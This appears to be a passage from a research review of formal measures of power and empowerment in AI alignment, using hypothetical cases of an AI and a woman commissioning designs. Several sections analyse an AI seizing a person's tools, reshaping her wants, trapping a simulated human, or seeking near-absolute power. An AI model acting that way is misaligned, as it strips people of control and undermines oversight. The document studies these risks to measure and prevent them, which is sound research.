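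Widening the scope of the AI's POWER would show that it has gained something in Revocable service. If its possible goals cover both projects, with a separate reward for each of the 32 combinations it can bring about, its POWER rises from 0.8 to 32/33, or about 0.97. But like the count of 32, this score mixes the AI's control over her with its ability in its own project.

In Menu control, her score stays at 0.8 only because we assume that the AI ignores her goals when it picks the menu. If it offered her the four designs she likes least, the best of them would be worth 4/9 (0.444) to her on average. If it always included her favourite, she would average 0.889. POWER as it stands cannot represent either case, because it holds the environment fixed while the goal varies. The AI is part of her environment, so if it learns what she wants and adjusts the menu, the environment changes with her goal.

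The changed-wants case scores 0.889 because POWER averages over the goals she might have, regardless of which one she actually has. A variant that Turner and colleagues propose for a different purpose can reflect the change. They note that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win, so the variant replaces the best possible policy with the one the agent would actually come up with for each goal. If we count her original wants as the goals, and she now makes design 5 whatever they were, her score falls to 0.5. It would stay at 0.889 if we counted her new wants, so someone still has to decide which wants are hers.

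The variant would also correct the score in Tool if she didn't know how to use the new equipment, leaving it at her old 0.8 until she learned.

### How much the score depends on goals

All these figures assume independent uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to this choice, and that under some distributions even a shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Likewise, if we were certain that the woman wanted design 1, which she can still make in Seizure, losing the tools for designs 3 and 4 would not reduce her POWER.

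In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney contrasts two kinds of agent. An *easy to please* agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible and mainly wants to avoid a few bad ones. A *hard to please* agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants the few good ones. We can treat the woman as an extreme case of each, assuming that the exceptional design is equally likely to be any of the eight.

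| Her possible goals | Baseline | Tool | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| Hard to please: one design worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Easy to please: one design worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she is hard to please, the seizure halves her POWER. If she is easy to please, her POWER stays the same, because only one design is bad and she still has two to choose from. Whatever distribution we choose, her POWER never rises in Seizure, because she gains no options, and never falls in Tool, because she keeps every option she had.

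Tarsney shows that many comparisons lack even this much agreement. He models an agent's position as the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. In the simplest version, an agent gains power if it can choose every lottery it could before and some new ones. A looser version also lets outcomes be relabelled, so control over any four designs counts as much as control over any other four. Neither version ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can reliably predict which position an agent with unknown goals will prefer.

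His proof compares two positions, which we can illustrate with the eight designs. In the first, the woman can rule out one design and gets one of the other seven at random. In the second, she can make one design three times as likely as each of the rest, so it has a 3/10 chance and the others have 1/10 each. Which position gives her more power depends on how easy she is to please. If she is easy to please, the first is worth 1 to her and the second 0.9. If she is hard to please, the first is worth 1/7, or about 0.14, and the second 0.3.

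This result limits both prediction and measurement, but Tarsney identifies an important exception. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An AI with a real chance of nearly absolute power might therefore have reason to seek it under most goals, unless doing so had serious drawbacks or its prospects were already good. The prediction is much weaker when an AI has many strong competitors and none of them has a realistic chance of that much control.

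Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other combination by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. The woman and the AI are in a similar position in Revocable service. Her power lasts only as long as the AI defers to her, and the definition does not capture this.

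The score also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Thorstad makes this point against the theorems with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If, as one could reply, a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

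The problem Thorstad raises for prediction also affects measurement. Suppose design 2 comes in forty colours and the analyst lists each as a separate outcome with its own independent reward. The woman then starts with 43 outcomes, and Seizure leaves her with 41. Her POWER falls only from 0.977 to 0.976, even though she loses the same tools as before. The analyst can fix this by giving similar outcomes similar rewards, but that requires knowing which differences matter to the woman.

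Having more options may also make someone worse off in ways the formula leaves out. Gallow notes that choosing among more options takes more effort, and that having more options than other people can breed resentment. POWER never falls when someone gains an option and loses nothing, because the best policy can ignore the new option without losing any value.

Oberman avoids averaging over goals by computing what a person can guarantee for each goal separately. Using the average requires defending a particular distribution, and the choice of distribution matters even more when adding up the POWER of several agents. With independent uniform rewards, the combined POWER of the woman and the AI falls from 1.6 to 1.556 in Seizure, so an AI told to maximise the total would leave her tools alone if its only choices were to leave them or seize them. If both are hard to please, the total rises from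 1 to 1.25, and the same AI would seize them.

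## When one agent's power costs another's

Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. It can show that the woman loses POWER in Seizure, but not when one agent's gain has to be another's loss. Showing that requires a model in which several agents have goals and respond to each other.

### POWER among several players

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend the measure to games in which all players act once, at the same time. Each player draws a goal at random. A *strategy* specifies what the player does for each goal it might draw, and it can involve chance, such as tossing a coin. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by changing only its own action while the others keep to their strategies, averaged over its possible goals:

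POWER of player i = average over i's goals of [expected reward of i's best action, given the others' strategies].

In their example of a team project, you have the most POWER if your teammates do whatever you ask, and the least if they sabotage whatever you try. Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get your way despite everyone else's best efforts to stop you, which is the idea behind guaranteed value. The published definition instead uses what the others actually do.

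In the single-agent version, the AI in Menu control could not adjust the menu to the woman's wants. Here it can, because its strategy may depend on anything it knows about her goal. With the same uniform rewards as before, her POWER is as follows:

| Case | AI tries to help her | AI ignores her wants | AI tries to thwart her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, once she has the equipment | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
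| Seizure, once the AI has her tools | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Revocable service | 0.889 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| Menu control | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.444 |

The definition can therefore distinguish Tool from Revocable service, which single-agent POWER scored the same as long as the AI complied. But computing her score requires first predicting the AI's strategy. Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, called inferring strategies "a whole new complex problem".

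### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos and Turner prove a theorem about constant-sum games. If the payoffs always add up to c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take one player with one particular goal. Its best action earns at least as much as the strategy it actually follows.
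2. Averaging over the player's goals, its POWER is at least its average actual reward.
3. Adding up over players, total POWER is at least the total of the average actual rewards.
4. The actual rewards add up to c in every outcome, so they also add up to c on average. Total POWER is therefore at least c.
5. The difference between total POWER and c is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own strategy. None of these gains can be negative, so the difference is zero only if every one of them is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

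In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the payoffs always sum to c = 0. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Neither can then expect more than 0 from any action, so each has a POWER of 0. If both always show heads, the matcher gets 1 and cannot improve on it, while the opponent gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each then has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2.

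More generally, if the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the opponent's is |2p − 1|. Each player's POWER depends only on how the *other* plays, so an AI that stops making exploitable mistakes can reduce a person's POWER without changing its own. Anyone tracking only the AI's POWER would miss this.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total POWER is higher the worse everyone plays. This comes close to implying that everyone would be better off playing badly, which is false in a zero-sum game. He suggested instead measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make a varying quantity look constant, and that our untrained intuitions about power are wrong here. In a chess game between two beginners, each could win by starting to play perfectly against the other's mistakes.

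Turner is right about what each beginner could do alone, but the two beginners cannot both win the same game. Total POWER includes opportunities that the players cannot all take. Kokotajlo's objection is a good reason not to use the total as a target, because an AI told to maximise it in a constant-sum game could succeed by getting everyone to play badly.

Shimi complained that the theorem is obvious, since better play in a constant-sum game leaves less for the others. It had not been obvious to Turner, who expected the total to stay constant however people played.

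The theorem makes a very strong assumption, because two players' payoffs can add up to a constant only if each player's goal is the exact reverse of the other's. The woman and the AI in the test cases have independent goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Stavrianos and Turner suggest a broader principle, *power-scarcity*, that one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. When a reader asked whether this holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that it was a conjecture.

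### When everyone wants the same thing

*Common-payoff* games, in which all players get the same reward, are the other extreme. Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win 1 if the coins match and both lose 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, and this time both receive a reward of 1. Better play can now raise total POWER, because each player benefits from the other's competence.

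Stavrianos suspects that with identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER. The modified game shows that identical rewards aren't enough, because the players still have to coordinate. If both toss their coins, neither can expect more than 0 by changing strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, but total POWER is 0 when it could be 2.

### An AI that adapts to a person who does not

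Most pairs of goals lie between these extremes. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study such cases by simulating two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that, by comparison, she seems not to learn at all.

For each pair of goals, the human agent first learns the policy that is best for her while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze her policy and train the AI against it. The AI's POWER in a given position is the average value of its best policy, and the human's POWER is the average value of her frozen policy against the trained AI. This may be less than she could achieve if she adapted too. Freezing her policy avoids the problem that a game can have several Nash equilibria that give the players different amounts of POWER.

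The smallest experiment uses a three-by-three grid. Each of the two agents can be in any cell, which makes 81 joint states. When the agents' goals are unrelated, the correlation between their POWER across these states is about −0.5. The human's POWER is highest when she is in the centre, where she has the most moves, and the AI is in a corner, where it has the fewest. Positions useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their final goals are unrelated, which Harris and Suo call *instrumental misalignment by default*.

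They then varied how often the two agents had identical goals. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. So on this grid, it isn't enough for the human that the AI's goals are unrelated to hers, because the AI would still tend to have more POWER when she had less.

This result depends on how the experiment defines a goal. Each agent's reward depends on where *both* agents are, so when the AI moves, the rewards available to the human change. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, because the agents can pass through each other on this grid. The correlation across the 81 states would then be zero. "Unrelated goals" here means that the two agents' rewards depend on their joint position in unrelated ways. The woman and the AI in the test cases are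 independent in a different sense, because they have separate projects.

When the human and the AI have identical goals, the correlation is 1 and the human benefits from the AI's freedom. Her POWER is 0.9139 when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, but 0.9206 when they swap places. Her score rises because the AI is the better player and uses the better position for her goals. The score therefore includes control that the AI holds, and if the AI's goals changed, she would be left with the worse position. Revocable service has the same problem.

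The next experiments use a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, and keep the goals unrelated. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents plan and whether they can occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

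Forbidding the agents to share a cell makes short-sighted agents less opposed, because adjacent agents get in each other's way and both lose POWER. It makes far-sighted agents more opposed, and the AI's POWER is then highest in states where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

Both versions without sharing have a correlation of −0.45, but only one shows the AI benefiting from trapping the human. A correlation summarises many situations and can hide the ones that matter. The test cases have the same problem. The correlation between the AI's POWER and the woman's is +1 across the baseline and Tool, −1 across the baseline and Seizure, and about −0.11 across all three. The combined figure doesn't describe what the AI gains by building or what the woman loses by theft.

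Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran, always with uniform rewards, and note that real rewards are often much sparser. The results also depend on how the AI behaves while the human learns. In early tests, a human trained alongside a predictable AI was easier to exploit than a human trained alongside a random one.

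### Measuring what one agent could do to another

POWER measures how well an agent can do for itself, so one agent's influence on another shows up only indirectly. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure that influence directly. The *one-step adversarial power* of agent j over agent i is

i's expected total reward if everyone follows their policy − i's expected total reward if j first takes the one action that is worst for i.

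After that one action, j returns to its usual policy. If i would lose the same 10 points whichever action j took, j has no power over i by this definition, because j cannot prevent the loss.

Li and Dennis train agents to avoid being in each other's power. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ (lambda) times the power that others have over it, where λ sets the weight on that risk. In one of their games, a player can choose a risky action worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, or a safe action that always yields 2. The penalty on the risky action is 3λ, which leaves it worth 3 − 3λ, so the player chooses the safe action if λ is above 1/3.

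The woman faces a similar choice in Revocable service. Handing over her tools raises her expected reward from 0.8 to 0.889, but it also gives the AI a one-step adversarial power of 0.889 − 0.111, or 0.778. She should keep her tools if λ is above about 0.11. Judged by averaged POWER, the handover was better as long as the AI was likely enough to comply.

The penalty has to apply in every state, including states the agents would never normally reach. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had just sabotaged it would stop guarding against that partner, since the model allows for only one act of sabotage. Li and Dennis prove that any finite game has, for any λ, an equilibrium in which every agent makes the best possible trade-off between reward and power. They prove this by turning the penalty into a small probability that an adversary takes over one of the other agents for a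 single step.

One training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one during training. Another, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), subtracts a power penalty from the reward at every step. To check what would have happened if the partner had acted differently, PRIM needs a simulator that can be reset.

Li and Dennis tested both methods in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup and share all the rewards. One cook has only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient spoils a soup. Each has a private pot, but a shared pot is closer to both. The cooks make eight soups if both use their private pots and nine if one of them uses the shared pot, but then the other can ruin that cook's soup.

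With λ at 0.25, PRIM reduced the power over the two cooks from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77, and lowered the average task reward from 104.9 to 94.4. In a more dangerous version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Cooks trained only on the task were exposed to average losses of about 140,000 and 242,000, which PRIM reduced to 138 and 132 with λ at 0.0001. SBPR left large risks, because harmful actions were so rare in training that the cooks had little chance to learn from them.

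These cooks have identical goals, so neither has any reason to harm the other. They still have a great deal of power over each other, and they can give it up only by making less soup. The measure's main weakness is that it covers only a single harmful step. An AI that needed several steps to lock someone out might score low at each step, and Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

### Power that an agent has not used

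Another flaw of one-step adversarial power is that an agent already doing its worst scores zero, because changing its action cannot make things worse. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, avoids this by considering all the attitudes one agent might take towards another. A's *potential power* over B is the extent to which B's welfare would change if A's sympathy for B changed. De Luca computes it by varying A's sympathy from −1 (hostile) to 1 (devoted), adding up how far B's payoff moves from its value at zero sympathy, and dividing by the range of B's possible payoffs.

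In his example, God chooses between salvation, worth 100 to Man, and damnation, worth −100, and is indifferent between them. Man has no choice to make. If God has no sympathy for Man, Man's expected payoff is 0. Any positive sympathy raises it to 100 and any negative sympathy lowers it to −100, so the changes add up to 200. Dividing by the range of Man's payoffs, also 200, gives God a potential power of 1, even though God may never favour or harm anyone. De Luca's earlier measure, the weight that B gives to A's payoff, would wrongly make Man appear to be the powerful one, because the only weight that could change anything here is the one God gives to Man's welfare.

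De Luca also uses a model of four peasants who sell their labour to one landowner. The more they work in total, the lower everyone's wage. A peasant who gives weight to the landowner's interests works more and earns more, while the other three earn less because the wage falls. If all four do the same, they all end up poorer. Submitting to someone else's power can therefore benefit the person who submits while harming other people, much as in Bystander.

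De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, simplifies the measure by comparing only the two extremes. The *relational potential power* of A over B is

ρ = (B's payoff if A wants only to help B − B's payoff if A wants only to harm B) ÷ (B's payoff if everyone wants only to help B − B's payoff if everyone wants only to harm B).

Players other than A pursue their own interests in the top line, while "everyone" in the bottom line includes B. A score of 1 means that A alone decides how well B does, and 0 means that A has no effect.

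We can compute both measures for the test cases at the moment the AI chooses, using the woman's average reward as her payoff. For Changed wants, we base the scores on her original wants.

| Case | The AI's choice | One-step adversarial power | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Share the equipment or withhold it | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Seizure | Take her tools or leave them | 0 | 0.22 |
| Revocable service | Which of eight designs to make | 0.78 | 1 |
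| Menu control | Which four designs to offer | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Changed wants | Which design to make her want | 0.39 | 1 |
| Bystander, user | Help or not | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Bystander, neighbour | Help the user or not | 0 | 0.22 |

One-step adversarial power ranks Tool above Seizure, the reverse of the ordinary verdict. The AI in Tool could have withheld the equipment, whereas the AI in Seizure is already doing the worst it can. The values of ρ are more sensible, since they are highest in Revocable service and Changed wants, the two disputed cases, where the AI alone can decide which design she ends up with. But ρ does not measure how the AI uses its power, so an AI that decided to leave her tools alone would also score 0.22.

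A measure of what the AI *could* do to a person therefore has to be used alongside a measure of how she is doing. Oberman also measures the two separately, scoring the person by her guaranteed value and the AI by how far it can shift events from what would happen without it.

De Luca's approach requires predicting how the players would behave under each set of attitudes. He assumes that they know each other's preferences and that they reach an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would be better for everyone. He notes that other assumptions could give different results.

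### When losing an option helps

De Luca also measures a player's power over its own payoff, which can be negative. In the game below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

The row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. The column player expects this and chooses Left, so the row player gets 1. If the row player wanted to minimise its own payoff, it would choose Down, the column player would choose Right, and the row player would get 2. Trying to do well lowers the row player's payoff by 1 out of a possible range of 3, so its power over its own payoff is −1/3. De Luca calls this the Self-Harm Paradox.

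In the same game, losing an option can increase a player's POWER. If the row player could no longer choose Up, the column player would choose Right, and the row player's POWER at equilibrium would rise from 1 to 2. A single agent in a fixed environment never gains POWER this way. Turner gives a similar example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner and Stavrianos leave such tactics out of their theory.

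For this reason, counting a person's options before and after an AI acts is less reliable when other agents respond to the change. The count works in the test cases because nobody else reacts when she loses her tools.

### Whether power itself is zero-sum

In these models, whether power is zero-sum depends on both the agents' goals and their environment. On the small grid, changing only the agents' goals moved the correlation between their POWER from −0.5 to 1. In the maze, changing the rules of movement altered the correlation while the goals stayed unrelated.

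*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up to Stavrianos and Turner's work, measures conflict as the difference between the total the players would get if each had their own favourite outcome and the most they can get together from a single outcome. This difference is 2 in matching pennies and 0 in the version where both players want the coins to match. The measure is crude, because the prisoner's dilemma described earlier also scores 2, even though both prisoners gain by cooperating, and because doubling all the payoffs doubles the score.

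Suppose the woman and an AI share the machine from the earlier example, which runs 10 hours a day, and each wants as many hours as possible. Their favourite outcomes add up to 20 hours, but they can have only 10 between them, so the difference is 10. At equilibrium their POWER adds up to 10. If she needs only 3 hours on the same machine and the AI only 7, the difference is zero. It is also zero if both want all 10 hours but they get a second machine.

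If the AI wants more hours, it may be able to choose between taking hers and buying the second machine, and so affect whether the game is zero-sum. A model that assumes a fixed supply of machine time leaves out that choice, which is the difference between Seizure and Tool.

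## Empowerment as an assistant's objective

POWER and the game-theoretic measures require a list of possible goals or payoffs. An AI assistant often lacks such a list because it does not know what the person it serves wants. *Empowerment* measures how many different results an agent's actions can produce, without reference to goals. Several research groups have proposed building assistants that increase the empowerment of the person they help instead of their own.

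### Channel capacity

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. Their advice to such agents is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They noticed that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options than others of their kind.

To put a number on this, they treat an agent's actions as a message and the state that follows as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the most information that can get through:

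empowerment = the largest possible I(A; S′).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last action, and I is the mutual information between A and S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones.

Suppose the woman can reliably bring about k different outcomes. Once an observer knows her action, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). H(S′) is greatest when all k outcomes are equally likely, which she can achieve by choosing among them at random. Each outcome then contributes (1/k) × log₂ k bits, so her empowerment is log₂ k bits in total. Four designs give 2 bits, and each doubling adds one bit.

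Taking the maximum over ways of choosing actions matters when many actions have the same effect. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, its actions carry about 0.08 bits, because it picks the remaining action only 1% of the time. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could pick that action half the time.

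Nobody expects an agent to choose its actions at random. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, the random choice that achieves the maximum only serves to calculate what the agent could do.

### Empowerment in the test cases

*Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information, computed under the policy a person actually follows. Recent methods for training assistants mostly estimate this version, because an assistant can observe what a person does but not everything she could do.

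To compute it, we assume the woman takes many commissions and each time her favourite is equally likely to be any of the eight designs. As before, she picks at random if she can't have her favourite. The last column is for a different woman, who has freely settled on design 1 and always wants it.

| Case | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment, varied wants | Effective empowerment, always wants design 1 |
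|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Seizure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revocable service, while the AI complies | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Menu control | 2 | 2 | 0 if design 1 is on the menu, 2 if not |
| Changed wants | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bystander, user | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bystander, neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AI's empowerment in its own project rises from 2 bits to 3 in both Tool and Seizure, while the woman's rises in Tool and falls in Seizure. As with POWER, the losses in Seizure and Bystander show up only in the scores of the people who suffer them.

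In Revocable service, the AI must comply somewhat more reliably for the handover to raise her empowerment than to raise her POWER. If the AI complies with probability p and otherwise makes one of the eight designs at random, her empowerment exceeds the baseline of 2 bits only when p is above about 0.84, compared with about 0.77 for POWER.

Effective empowerment drops to zero in Changed wants, where the AI makes the woman always pick the same design. That seems like the right result, but the measure is also zero for the woman who freely settled on design 1. The two women differ in how they came to want what they want, and that difference can't be seen in their current choices or the results of those choices.

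The settled woman's scores cause two further problems. First, seizure doesn't lower her score, which may be fair as long as she never changes her mind. Second, if the AI removes design 1, she picks at random among the other four, and her effective empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits. An assistant maximising this score would have a reason to frustrate or unsettle people who know what they want.

### An assistant that clears the way

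In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Their robot would consider the person's empowerment, its own, and how much the person's actions can affect the robot. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tested it with real people.

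Their example is a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. To encourage the second kind of help, Du and colleagues add a term to the assistant's reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment.

The ordinary reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

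In their first test, a simulated person on a grid tries to reach a goal square but is blocked by objects too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can move these blocks but doesn't know the goal. Du and colleagues compared the empowerment assistant with one that guesses the goal from the person's movements. With four blocks around the person and only two possible goals, the guessing assistant always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average.

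This help resembles Tool, because the path stays open after the assistant has finished, provided that it doesn't move the blocks back.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played with a software copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so at each moment Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Random disturbances also spread the final positions, so this measure can be high even when the player has little control. Du and colleagues concede that it assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

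Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that received the empowerment bonus, compared with 17% with one that did not. They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of survey questions. Some said the lander was steadier but they had less control over moving left and right. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

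The higher success rate measures how well the player and the copilot perform together. In a simulated version of the test, a pilot that never touched the controls also landed more often with the bonus, in 9.7% of attempts instead of 5.9%, and that gain cannot come from the pilot having more control. Nobody tested whether the human players had become better at landing alone, and the experiment varied the order of the two copilots so that practice would not affect the comparison. The help therefore looks more like Revocable service than Tool.

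### Estimating influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced random simulations with a method that learns from what people actually do. It estimates the effective empowerment of a person working with an assistant:

effective empowerment = average of the sum over t of γᵗ × I(person's action at time t; a later state).

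The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and that number tends to be larger when γ is close to 1. Because the objective adds up the person's influence over time, the assistant has a reason to help her reach situations where her actions will matter, as well as to increase her influence now.

The method uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from false ones:

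1. The person and the assistant act together, and the system records their situations, their actions and the states that came later.
2. One network turns a situation and both parties' actions into a list of numbers. A second does the same without the person's action, and a third turns a later state into such a list.
3. Training presents a batch of situations and later states in which each situation has one true partner. It adjusts the networks until the lists for true partners match closely and the lists for other pairs do not.
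4. The match from the first network then estimates how much more likely a later state is after that situation and those actions than in general, on a logarithmic scale. The match from the second gives the same estimate without knowledge of the person's action.
5. Subtracting the second match from the first leaves an estimate of how much the person's action changed the chance of the later state. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, and the process repeats with new experience.

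In the earlier example of two buttons that light different lamps, learning that the woman pressed the left button raises the probability that the red lamp lights from 0.5 to 1. The reward is therefore log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 bit.

With two blocks on the grid, this assistant eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' older method. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested a cooking game with a simulated cook that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and the new assistant averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the older method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was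 nearly full.

These scores measure how the cook and assistant performed as a team, and no real people took part. They show that the assistant was useful while it was present, but not what a person could do after it left.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and reward. For γ close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward,

where β measures how strongly the person favours better actions and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore rules out a low average reward. The theorem assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that she can eventually reach every state. The second assumption fails in Seizure, where six designs are permanently out of her reach. The first makes the result an average over many goals, so it guarantees nothing about the one she has.

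Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the method's reward would train an AI to reduce someone's empowerment, for instance to handicap a political opponent.

### Training a coding assistant on text alone

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long passage that rests on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and the programmer then has to repair it. Their method, called Empower, teaches the assistant when to stop, using only finished programs:

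1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that actually follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

For example, after a programmer begins a loop, the rest of the line may be nearly certain, but what the loop should do is not. The assistant learns to finish the line and leave the next decision to the programmer. It can learn this without anyone rating its suggestions or telling it the programmer's goal.

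Predictable text gives a programmer little effective empowerment, because her next token cannot carry more information about the later text than there is uncertainty about that token. The assistant can therefore write such text for her. Unpredictable text does not always give her more, since a token that is hard to predict may still have little effect on what follows. Even when it has an effect, the effect may not matter. A variable's name, for instance, recurs throughout a program but makes no difference to whether the program works.

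The training text came from 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by a language model instead of a person. Ellis and colleagues then tested the assistants on 554 other problems. A second language model simulated the programmer, and could accept or reject each suggestion before adding some code of its own. The figures below compare the percentage of problems solved with these assistants and with assistants fine-tuned to suggest the next 20 tokens every time.

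| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | 20-token training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 107% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 191% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 72% |

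Ellis and colleagues report an average rise of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches only one of the six pairings of programmer and assistant. The average of the six is about 107%. The fine-tuned assistants were also a weak baseline, since untrained ones often did better. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens reached 19.8%, not far below Empower's 21.8%. Empower still had the highest success rate in every pairing. The paper gives no success rate for the simulated programmer working alone, so the results rank the assistants but don't show how much any of them helped.

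Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant used Empower and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
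| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. More people (61%) also found Empower's suggestions relevant, but with 18 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

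These are good evidence that the assistant interrupted less and left more decisions to the programmer, but they don't measure lasting capability. The only unassisted session came first, so the study could not detect whether people had learned anything or become more dependent. Another of Ellis and colleagues' scores, which they used only with the simulated programmers, gets worse the more code the programmer has to write. That makes sense if the goal is to save time, but programmers also practise by writing code.

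### Influence without reaching one's goals

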